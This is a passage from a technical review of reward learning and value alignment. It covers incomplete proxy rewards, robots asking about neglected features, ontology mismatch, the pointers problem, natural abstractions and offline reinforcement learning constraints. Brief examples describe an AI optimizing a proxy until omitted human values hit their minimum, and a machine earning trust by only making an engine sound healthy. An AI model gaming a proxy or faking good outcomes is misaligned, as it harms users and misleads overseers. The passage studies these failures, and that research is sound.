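During the demonstrations, distance from the laptop was correlated with distance from the person. A robot that optimizes only distance from the laptop has no reason to preserve that correlation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when leaving something out of a reward function is certain to do harm.

In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and the person's utility $U$ rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The machine maximizes a proxy reward that rises with only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$. All three functions are continuous.

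Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy reward, so the machine would not have settled.

They illustrate the model with a site that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and quality in the proxy. Suppose that those two start at 1 each and the others at 7, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the machine treats the two attributes in each pair equally:

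| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimizing the proxy raises utility from 16 to 20, the highest possible value. Further optimization leaves people worse off than at the start, although the proxy reward keeps rising.

The loss in this example is limited. The second theorem gives the condition under which it can be as large as one likes, namely that for every utility level $u$, the set

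$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than $u$. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, every attribute it omits and every $u$, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that full optimization pushes utility down to $u$ or below.

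Suppose an app divides 100 minutes of someone's day between videos and messages from friends, and the benefit of each is the logarithm of the minutes spent on it. An even split gives a total benefit of 7.8. If the app maximizes a proxy that counts only videos, but must leave at least one minute for messages, the total falls to 4.6. If it can cut messages to a millionth of a minute, the total is −9.2, and the total keeps falling without limit as the minimum gets smaller. The condition would fail if every extra minute of video fully made up for a lost minute of messages. The total benefit would then be the same however the app divided the time.

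The theorem therefore implies disaster only when the missing attribute can get bad enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere and the machine can make it that bad. Both conditions may hold for a self-driving car that ignores its distance from cyclists, but neither holds for one that ignores the color of the houses it passes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the machine keeps every missing attribute at its current level, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. But it is hard to hold attributes constant when nobody has listed them, so research on side effects tries to limit the machine's overall effect on the world.

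The other remedy is for the person to keep updating the proxy. At the start of the table, a small amount of resources adds seven times as much utility when spent on revenue or quality as on diversity or well-being, so the proxy covers the right attributes. When all four reach 5, that advantage is gone, and the person should change the proxy or stop the machine. The proof that updating works assumes that the machine doesn't waste resources, that it changes the world only slightly between updates, and that the person knows which attributes currently matter most, including those the proxy leaves out.

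### Indifference or inattention

Putting a feature on the list doesn't ensure that people will demonstrate it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The cup passes at varying distances from a laptop, and the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or was too busy to control it.

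They model this by giving each feature $\phi_i$ its own reliability $\beta_i$, which represents how much attention the person pays to it:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects behavior. It is zero if the person doesn't care about the feature ($\theta_i = 0$) or cares but isn't paying attention to it ($\beta_i = 0$). A learner can't distinguish these two cases by seeing more demonstrations of the same kind.

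The robot can at least find out which features are in doubt, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they control it. If a cup passes the laptop at 39, 40, 40 and 41 centimeters in four demonstrations, the variance is 0.67. At 15, 35, 50 and 60 centimeters, the average is still 40 but the variance is 383. What counts as high variance depends on the feature, so Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who do or don't attend to each feature and record the resulting variances. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of neglected features that best explains the variances it observed.

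However, a feature can have low variance even when the person isn't paying attention to it. If the laptop always stands in a far corner, its distance from the cup may hardly change whatever the person does, and the test would probably count the feature as well demonstrated. The test also treats the features' variances as independent, but features often vary together, as with the laptop and the person's body.

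When the robot finds a doubtful feature, it names it, for instance by saying it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on that feature. When learning from the new demonstrations, it assumes the demonstrator paid high attention to the named feature and low attention to the others. For the original demonstrations, it assumes the reverse.

In a simulated task, a robot arm carried a coffee cup, and four features mattered: distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and the cup's tilt. The simulated person gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more at the robot's request. Targeted requests recovered the true reward with fewer demonstrations than requests about random features, and did nearly as well as requests from a robot that knew which features the person had neglected.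 Asking about height above the table helped little, because attending to the other three features already kept the cup at a good height.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm under three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, showed them the movement it would make, or named the feature it was unsure about. On a scale where 1 is the best possible reward, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but worsened it by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its movement.

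Most of this benefit seems to have come from the robot having information about what people were attending to. When the researchers ignored that information and weighted all demonstrations equally, the demonstrations that followed a named feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed statistically significantly. But that weighting is well justified only when the robot has named a feature.

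The study also leaves the original ambiguity largely untested. Merker and colleagues told every participant to care about all four features, so nobody was indifferent to any of them, and the robot always named the right one. A request to focus on the laptop might also lead an indifferent person to avoid it, simply because the robot brought it up. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all, which would address the ambiguity more directly.

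Even a correct question can be unclear. According to the appendix to *Robots That Know What to Ask*, some participants took a question about distance to the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer to the laptop than before, while others moved as far away as they could.

### Who writes the list

These questions can only be about features already on the robot's list. A missing feature has no recorded variance, so the test can't flag it. The list also has to be short, because the robot compares every possible set of neglected features. With 4 features there are 16 sets, and with 20 there are more than a million.

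In one simulation, Merker and colleagues added the distances from an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker to the four relevant features, and had a language model, GPT-5.2, remove those that didn't matter. They told it to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to drop the feature in unclear cases. This avoids needless questions about objects such as the fork, but it also excludes unusual preferences. For example, the robot would not ask about the bowl even if it were an heirloom that its owner wanted the robot to stay well away from.

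In the follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows people two movements and asks which they prefer, which takes them less effort than giving another demonstration. The robot starts with no assumption about how much the neglected features matter, and with weights near zero for features a language model labels irrelevant. In simulation, this starting point beat the standard one by up to 30.8% when only a few questions were answered. In a study with people, the starting point and an explanation of what to look for each improved the learned reward. The method still assumes a list of candidate features, and the more probability the robot assigns to the bowl being irrelevant, the less it gains from asking about it.

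A person can also extend the vocabulary with features the designer didn't think of. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the robot asks for a new feature when its confidence in explaining a push falls below a threshold. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it steadily away. Each position should score lower on closeness than those before it, so a path of 21 positions gives a neural network 210 comparisons to learn the feature from. The robot then goes back to the push it couldn't explain and learns from it. The results were less clear when beginners taught the features in a simulator.

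Adding a feature after every surprise can cause new errors, because the robot may use the added feature as a stand-in for one it still lacks. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) therefore has the robot first check whether it lacks a feature or has learned an existing one too narrowly to recognize it in new surroundings. If it has learned the feature too narrowly, it trains that feature further instead of adding another.

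Language models can now propose features as well as remove them. In Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, a language model generates hidden preferences that could explain a change in someone's behavior, and queries the person when it is uncertain. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) starts from spoken corrections. When a user tells the robot not to spill coffee on a laptop, a language model can add a feature for the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronics and remove a feature for a nearby bowl. A method that could only add features, not broaden them, scored a perfect 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when the robot needed a more general version of one it had.

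With this system, a person can add something missing from the original list, such as the heirloom bowl. But if the system removes the bowl because the user mentioned only the laptop, it may again assume that the user doesn't care about something they just weren't thinking about. The user also has to notice a mistake before correcting it. A robot that has learned to avoid a laptop instead of the person next to it behaves well as long as the two stay together, so the user may have nothing to correct until someone moves the laptop.

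## When people and the learner use different concepts

When a robot lacks a feature for distance from someone's body, a person can add it and leave the rest of the robot's description unchanged. The problem is harder when the person and the robot describe the same things but group them differently. Suppose a gardener sorts plants into flowers and weeds, while a weeding robot sorts them by species. The gardener wants poppies in the border but not among the carrots, so no ranking of species captures this preference, and a longer list of species wouldn't help. The robot has to translate between two sets of concepts. Researchers often call this difference in concepts an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things that a model of the world contains.

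People's concepts also affect what they do, and so what a learner can infer from watching them. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who stands in a bike lane while waiting to cross the road. The person may not know what a bike lane is, or may not be thinking about it. An observer who assumes the person understands the street perfectly might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

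### Inferring what Alice wants and what she sees

A construal is the simplified picture of a situation that a person plans with. In Rane and colleagues' main example, Alice wants a coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. Some are unlocked, and she could walk through them, but she treats every building as an obstacle, so she goes to the fast-food place. A learner that assumes she knows about the unlocked doors infers that she prefers fast food. Her mistake is like overlooking a packet of peanuts, but it involves a whole category of things, so it affects every route she plans.

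Rane and colleagues propose inferring the reward function and the construal together:

$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)\,P(R, \tilde T)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the route the person took, $R$ is the reward function, and $\tilde T$ describes where the person believes each action leads. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that $\tilde T$ equals $T$, which describes where actions really lead.

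Suppose Alice makes three trips, and she can reach a bakery without cutting through a building only on the first one. She goes to the bakery on that trip and to a fast-food place on the other two. When she thinks she can reach both places, she chooses her favorite 95% of the time.

| What Alice prefers | Does she know about the doors? | Chance of these three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.2% |
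| Fast food | Yes | 4.5% |
| Bakery | No | 95% |
| Fast food | No | 5% |

A learner that considers only the hypotheses in which she knows about the doors ends up 95% sure that she prefers fast food. One that starts with equal belief in all four hypotheses ends up 91% sure that she prefers the bakery. The second learner reaches this conclusion because it saw her trip to the bakery. If it had seen only three trips to fast-food places, with the bakery in a closed courtyard each time, it would put the chance that she prefers the bakery at 35%.

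Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in three simulated mazes, where some blocks had openings that a walker could use as shortcuts. Each walker preferred either a pink goal or a yellow one, and either used the openings or treated every block as solid. When walkers used the openings, inferring the reward alone worked as well as joint inference. The hardest case was a walker who preferred the pink goal but ignored the openings, and so could reach it in only one maze. Inferring the reward alone gave high confidence that this walker preferred yellow, while joint inference correctly identified pink.

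They also give an upper limit on how much the choice between the two methods can change the learner's performance:

$$|v_{\text{joint}} - v_{\text{reward only}}| \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

Each $v$ is the total discounted reward the learner earns on the real task. The last factor measures the person's worst error about where an action leads, and runs from 0 to 2. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1. If the person's worst error is to misjudge the chance of some outcome by one percentage point, the factor is 0.02 and the limit is 1.8. Alice is completely wrong about what happens if she tries an unlocked door, so for her the factor is 2 and the limit is 180. This limit is uninformative, because total discounted reward always lies between −10 and 10, so no two policies can differ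 by more than 20. The bound therefore shows that small misunderstandings do limited harm, but the mazes are better evidence that large ones can do a lot of harm.

Rane and colleagues tested whether people reason about construals by showing 100 participants replays of the walkers' routes. They asked whether each walker had realized that the openings were passable and whether the walker preferred pink. In the hardest case, 70% identified the preferred goal correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. The joint learner's answers correlated with people's at 0.97 and the reward-only learner's at 0.76, but each correlation is based on four cases. The instructions also told participants that walkers might not notice the openings, so a goal might seem out of reach. The study shows that people can use this information, but not that they would think of it unprompted.

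*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that a machine and a person must align their descriptions of a situation before they can align their values. Alice's trips suggest that the order can't be that strict, because the learner infers that she doesn't know about the doors partly from evidence that she likes the bakery.

### Judging similarity as people do

Rane and colleagues' learner chose from construals that the researchers had written in advance. A more general approach is to give a learner people's sense of which things are alike. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether this helps the learner learn values quickly and safely.

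Researchers wrote descriptions of 50 morally relevant actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People judged how similar the actions were and scored each from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, fairness and loyalty. A simulated agent then had 1,000 turns, and on each it chose one of ten actions and received roughly the score people had given that action. The agent learned from 25 of the actions, and the researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

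The agent predicted an action's score from the scores of similar actions, using fixed similarity judgments. If people disapprove of stealing candy, an agent with human-like judgments will expect them to disapprove of stealing a purse too. An agent that judges similarity by the length of the text will treat "steal candy" and "share candy" as the same, because both have 11 characters.

Wynn and colleagues measured how closely similarity judgments from various language models matched people's. For morality, this match correlated with the agent's average score at 0.36 during learning and 0.63 on new actions. As their theory predicted, the match mattered most for similarities between actions the agent had tried and those it hadn't, where its correlation with the score on new actions was 0.77.

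The evidence on safety during learning is weaker. Wynn and colleagues counted an action as bad if it scored below 50. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, models that matched people more closely took slightly more bad actions while learning, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.22. When choosing among new actions, these models took fewer bad ones on every scale except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty varies too much from person to person for shared similarity judgments to help.

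In a control experiment, an agent learning morality took about 38 bad actions when it used people's similarity judgments and 594 when it used judgments based on text length. The length-based judgments did better when actions were scored by text length instead. In another test, gradually moving each model's judgments toward people's improved its results, which suggests that the match itself helps. However, people may call two actions similar partly because both seem wrong. If so, their similarity judgments already contain some of the values the agent is supposed to learn.

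The researchers also let nine chatbots choose actions directly. The correlation with average score fell to 0.1, probably because most of the chatbots rarely chose a bad action. No direct follow-up appears to have used a harder task, or one person's own similarity judgments instead of an average. The latter would be a better test for values on which people differ.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

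Even if a learner starts with concepts its designers understand, it may replace them as it learns. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a machine that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, a goal its designers specified in terms of the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

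De Blanc's solution is to match each state in the new model with states in the old one. Let $m(s_0 \mid s)$ be the degree to which new state $s$ corresponds to old state $s_0$, with the degrees for each new state adding up to 1. The value of a new state is then the weighted average of the old values:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s_0} m(s_0 \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s_0)$$

To find the match, a program searches for a pair of translations between the two models, one in each direction. With a good pair, the program can translate a state from either model into the other, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as the original model gives. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

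De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The program split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle positions. It matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, so the goal stayed at the right-hand end. If the agent had instead valued the four positions at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new positions would be worth 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

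De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, assumes the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and becomes impractical for large models. It also returns the best available match in the new model, even when that match is poor.

### What people's values refer to

Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes the same difficulty between a person and a machine that tries to help them. The argument has four premises:

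1. People care about how the world is, and not just how it looks to them. Someone can want strangers they'll never meet to be happy.
2. They care about things such as people and trees, which they infer from what they see and hear. They don't care directly about molecules.
3. These things belong to the person's own model of the world, which may be wrong. Someone might want ghosts to be happy.
4. A machine that predicts the world better than the person does will have a different model.

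The machine may predict badly if it uses the person's model, but its own model may not contain the things the person values. Wentworth concludes that the machine needs a way to work out what, if anything, the person's concepts correspond to in the world.

Watching the person longer doesn't solve this, because people act on what they believe. Wentworth imagines a machine that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if a picture shows a mass grave on the news, but misses killings the pictures don't show. The machine may conclude that the person only wants mass killings kept out of the news.

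False beliefs may matter less than the ghost example suggests, because most people who stopped believing in ghosts would care about their families as much as before. But someone whose whole idea of duty rested on pleasing their ancestors' ghosts might not know what to want after losing that belief, and a machine couldn't find the answer in their past behavior.

A review published with *The Pointers Problem* objects that people are learners too. Their values may apply to a loose picture of the world that many detailed models could fill in, as long as each one comes with a map back to the picture. This works well for questions the picture leaves open, such as what trees are made of, but it's less clear that it works for things the picture gets wrong.

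A person can also benefit from concepts they don't share. A driver who wants her engine in good condition can trust a mechanic whose idea of "good condition" involves parts she has never heard of. A machine could use its own concepts too, if she had good reason to think they match what she cares about. But she would have to judge this from what she can observe, so a machine that only made the engine sound healthy might also earn her trust.

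### Whether different minds find the same concepts

The problem would be smaller if people and machines tended to arrive at the same concepts, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. *Natural Abstractions* summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. Wentworth's example is "tree". An observer who examines one tree learns about others, so even an alien would have a reason to group them together.

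Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a match is certain. Suppose a person and a machine make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each uses a concept $\Lambda$ that explains everything the parts have to do with each other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The person's concept is then guaranteed to be a function of the machine's, whatever concept the machine uses, if and only if either part alone is enough to determine the person's concept:

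$$\Lambda_{\text{person}} = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. Someone can measure it in either half of a container, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about one half by examining the other.

The requirement is necessary because the machine's concept could be a complete description of $X_1$, which accounts for all the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$. The person's concept must then be computable from $X_1$ alone, and by the same reasoning from $X_2$ alone. The requirement is sufficient because anything that can be computed from either part alone is information they share, and the machine's concept contains all the information they share. Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, which is more useful because exact cases are rare.

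Some things people value don't meet these conditions. For example, someone may value a bowl because it belonged to her grandmother, but unlike the bowl's color, that history can't be learned from either half of the bowl. The theorem also requires the person and the machine to agree in their predictions, whereas the pointers problem arises partly because the machine predicts better than the person. The theorem shows only that a translation exists, so the person and the machine still have to work out which words refer to which concepts.

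Evidence is mixed on whether neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, which is how *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that when Gröger and colleagues corrected for the way model size inflates similarity scores, the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared, although larger models still agreed more about which items are each other's nearest neighbors. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the correction itself can remove the overall trend, so whether overall similarity increases with size remains open.

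Some of the similarity also comes from the networks' shared design. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored only 0.612. All these comparisons are between machines, which could resemble one another without sharing people's concepts. Where language models do share people's concepts, they may have learned them from human writing rather than independently.

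### Putting a preference into words

Because people and language models share a language, a learner could state a preference in words before acting on it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inferring the Unspoken*, with 290 preferences about household tasks, such as keeping perishable food in the fridge. A model received three demonstrations by a simulated user and then an incomplete instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a new scene. The researchers counted how many steps they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn its plan into the correct one:

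| What the model does | Average error, Gemini 3.1 Pro (video) | Average error, GPT-5.5 (written action logs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plans directly from the demonstrations | 16.6 | 14.0 |
| States the preference it infers, then plans | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Plans from the correct preference | 5.2 | 5.0 |

Stating the preference roughly halved the error, but much of the improvement also appeared when the researchers told models to infer the preference and output only the plan. Inferring the preference seems to matter more than writing it down, though writing it down reduced the error further and lets a person check the inferred preference.

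Xu and colleagues also argue that words help preferences carry over to new scenes, because a sentence leaves out details of the room. For preferences about the order of tasks, moving to a different room reduced GPT-5.5's accuracy at naming the preference from 87% to 78%, and Gemini's from 68% to 52%. But GPT-5.5 worked from written logs and Gemini from video. This comparison shows that the form of the input matters, but it doesn't test whether putting the preference into words helps, because both models had to do that. A direct test would measure how much worse planning gets in a new room with and without a stated preference.

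The researchers also started from preferences they could describe in a phrase, so the benchmark doesn't test preferences that people act on but struggle to express. Even a clear phrase depends on shared concepts. A robot can't infer from "Keep perishable food in the fridge" whether this user counts tomatoes as perishable.

### What human concepts leave out

Without any demonstrations, GPT-5.5 named the right preference about half the time, and 82% of the time for preferences about where things go and how to handle them. It had evidently learned what people usually want, but this knowledge is less helpful for a user with unusual habits.

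Human concepts can also lack distinctions that matter to everyone. Suppose someone had built an action vocabulary from surgeons' records before anyone knew about germs. It would probably have had the same label for operating with washed hands and operating with unwashed hands, although every patient wanted to survive and washing improved their chances. Asking surgeons which operations seemed alike wouldn't have separated the two either.

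A vocabulary built from Alice's routes would have the same weakness. If it treated every building as an obstacle, a learner using it could predict her trips almost perfectly yet never take her to the bakery in the courtyard. Rane and colleagues' learner avoids this by interpreting her actions with her construal and planning with the real map. This works only because the real map already marks the unlocked doors. Once the learner tells Alice about those doors, her next trip will show which place she prefers, even when the bakery is in a closed courtyard.

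## Keeping to demonstrated actions in offline reinforcement learning

A learner with an accurate map can send Alice through a door she has never used. Many learners instead have only a record of what people did and what happened next. In offline reinforcement learning, a learner has to find a good policy from a fixed record like this, without trying any actions itself. This suits areas such as driving, medicine and robotics, where trial and error can be expensive or dangerous.

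Each entry in the record contains a situation, an action, the reward that followed and the next situation. The rewards usually come from the designer, so the learner isn't trying to infer what people value. Human behavior matters here because it limits which actions the learner may take.

The simplest way to use such a record is behavior cloning, which copies each action as often as people took it. Offline reinforcement learning is meant to combine what different people did best. If one driver merges well and another parks well, the learner should do both well, and so drive better than either.

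### Errors about actions nobody took

Suppose in some situation people took two actions, worth 1 and 2. Nobody took a third action, which is worth 0, but the learner's neural network estimates its value at 5. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate picks the third. If it could practice, it would try the action, discover that it is worth 0 and correct the estimate. An offline learner can't try the action, so its estimate stays wrong.

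This mistake is called extrapolation error, a term that Han and colleagues trace to work by Fujimoto, Meger and Precup in 2019. It also distorts the values of actions that people did take. The learner computes an action's long-run score from the best score available in the next situation, so with a discount factor of 0.9, an action that leads to this situation scores 4.5 instead of 1.8 (ignoring any immediate reward). The action before that scores 4.05 instead of 1.62. The learner may then seek out a situation where it will do something useless.

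Picking the highest estimate also makes errors more harmful than their average size suggests. Suppose the best recorded action is worth 2, every unseen action is worth 0, and the learner's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 unseen actions, the highest estimate among them will be about 1.5 on average, which is below 2. With 100, it will be about 2.5. A longer list of actions can therefore make the learner choose a worse action, even if each estimate is as accurate as before.

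### Two ways to stay close to the record

Most remedies keep the learner's policy $\pi$ close to $\pi_H$, the policy of the people in the record. A distribution constraint penalizes the learner for choosing actions with different probabilities than people did. A common version maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}[Q(s,a)] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_H(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

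where $Q$ is the long-run score, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The best policy then has the same form as in DPO, with each action's human probability multiplied by $e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$.

A support constraint only requires the learner to keep to the support of $\pi_H$, here the actions that people took more often than a threshold $\epsilon$. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* builds this into the calculation of the scores:

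$$\mathcal{T}_\epsilon Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a':\, \pi_H(a' \mid s') > \epsilon} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The learner repeats this update until the scores settle. It takes the maximum only over supported actions, so in the example above the maximum is 2 rather than 5, and the false estimate never affects scores in earlier situations.

The restriction has a cost if the unseen action really is worth 5. Let $Q^*$ be the true scores when every action is allowed, and $Q^*_\epsilon$ the scores when only supported actions are. If $\delta(\epsilon)$ is the most that the restriction can change any score in one update of $Q^*$, then

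$$\max_{s,a} |Q^*(s,a) - Q^*_\epsilon(s,a)| \le \frac{\delta(\epsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

If the gap of 3 between the unseen action and the best recorded one is the largest anywhere, $\delta(\epsilon)$ is 2.7 and the limit is 27, because the learner might lose 2.7 at every step. But this limit depends on the true values of the excluded actions, which we can't learn from the record.

The practical algorithm is also looser than the definition. Checking every situation is infeasible, so the algorithm only requires the logarithm of the human probability to exceed $\log \epsilon$ on average. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1%, and the learner takes an action with a human probability of 90% in nine situations out of ten and an action with a human probability of one in ten billion in the tenth. The average logarithm is −2.4, which is above the required −4.6. A designer who wants the constraint for safety would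 have to check the rare cases separately.

### When people agree in some places and not in others

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* that distribution constraints work poorly on real records, because people's behavior varies much more in some situations than in others. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but only some merge onto a highway quickly and safely, while many hesitate or merge dangerously. A good learner should copy people closely at the light and depart from the average when merging, but a distribution constraint applies the same weight in every situation.

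Suppose 10% of drivers merge well, which is worth 2, and the other 90% hesitate, which is worth 1. At the light, 99.9% stop, which is worth 2, and 0.1% drive on. The learner has very little data about driving on, so it wrongly estimates that action's value at 5.

| Constraint | How often the learner merges well | How often it runs the light |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 23% | 2% |
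| KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 45% | 29% |
| KL penalty, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 86% | 99% |
| Support, $\epsilon = 1\%$ | 100% | 0% |

No weight gives good results in both places. The support constraint does, but only because the threshold happens to fall between 0.1% and 10%. If 2% of drivers ran the light, it would allow the learner to do so every time, whereas the KL penalty would at least keep some connection to how rarely people do it. (Quantilization turns a limit of that kind into a guarantee about the possible loss.)

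Singh and colleagues tested the argument in a maze with narrow hallways and wide rooms. In the recorded data, the agent headed for the goal in the hallways but wandered in the rooms, where it was unlikely to hit a wall. Learners trained with two standard methods copied the wandering and got stuck. When the researchers loosened the constraint to stay close to the recorded actions, the learners hit the hallway walls instead.

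Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of an action according to how much more often the learner takes it than people did. If people merge well 10% of the time and the learner always does, the learner takes that action 10 times as often. The formula Singh and colleagues give then lowers the action's estimated value by 9 times the penalty's weight. Their version, ReDS, adds a second policy to find actions that are common in the record but turn out badly, and lowers the values of those too. ReDS reached the goal in 80% of attempts.

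ReDS was then tested on four harder datasets, built for the purpose, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. On the two with the most uneven behavior, ReDS scored 73 and 53, while ordinary CQL scored 55 and 42. On the other two, ReDS scored 74 and 45, while CQL scored 73 and 50. Two older methods that also aim to constrain only the support scored 0 on all four datasets, so a support constraint does not guarantee success.

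Standard benchmarks partly hid the problem because much of their data comes from artificial agents whose training method keeps their actions about equally random across situations. By Singh and colleagues' measure, the required departure from recorded behavior varied four to nine times as much in their new maze data as in the standard maze data. Records of real people's behavior may well be closer to the new datasets, though the researchers built these to be difficult.

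### Constraints in 2025 and 2026

Methods designed to keep a learner within the support can still pull it toward common actions. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the practical version of Supported Policy Optimization adds a multiple of $\log \pi_H(a \mid s)$ to each action's value. In the merging example, a multiple of 1 gives hesitating an advantage of log 9, or about 2.2, which is more than the 1 point by which merging well is better. The learner therefore hesitates every time, although both actions are well within the support.

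Gao and colleagues replace the logarithm with a step function that gives the same bonus to every action above a threshold and no bonus to those below it. On nine simulated walking and running datasets, the total score rose from 773 to 818, with the largest gains where the recorded behavior was mediocre. In six mazes, the total rose only from 360 to 374.

The step makes the threshold more important. When Gao and colleagues set it too low, the learner used actions whose values it had estimated badly, and when they set it too high, the learner excluded good ones. A small error in an action's estimated frequency can also move the action across the step. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated frequencies with a diffusion model, which can represent complicated patterns of behavior. With a less accurate estimator, the method did poorly in many environments.

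Han and colleagues place the main types of constraint on a single scale. With the scale of the values fixed, their formula for the learner's policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_H(a \mid s)^{k}\, e^{Q(s,a)}$$

At $k = 0$, the formula restricts the learner to actions people took but ignores how often they took them, which gives a support constraint. At $k = 1$ it gives the KL penalty, and as $k$ grows the learner increasingly copies the most common action. In the merging example, the learner merges well 73% of the time at $k = 0$, 23% at $k = 1$ and 0.4% at $k = 3$. The algorithm adjusts $k$ during training. In practice, $k$ often rose at first, when the value estimates were poor, and fell later as they improved. At any one time, though, the algorithm uses the same $k$ at the red light and on the highway.

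Their method had the highest total on NeoRL2, a benchmark that includes blood sugar control and nuclear fusion, with 512 points against 449 for the next best. They also found that any such constraint has a weakness, because the learner can avoid guessing the value of unfamiliar actions only if it recognizes them as unfamiliar, and it can fail to do so. On two walking datasets, one estimator of human behavior gave too high a probability to actions that the researchers had deliberately distorted, and the learner did worse.

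Another family of methods avoids estimating the values of unseen actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) replaces the maximum with an expectile, a kind of average that gives extra weight to high values. If people took the actions worth 1 and 2 equally often, the expectile at setting $\tau$ is $1 + \tau$, which gives 1.5 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 1.9 at $\tau = 0.9$. The false estimate of 5 is never used. *PIQL* (Han, Afifi and Marot, 2026) found that the results depend heavily on $\tau$. Its method adjusts $\tau$ automatically, giving high values more weight when the learner's policy resembles the recorded one, and uses a support constraint to choose actions.

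### Compressing demonstrations into a vocabulary

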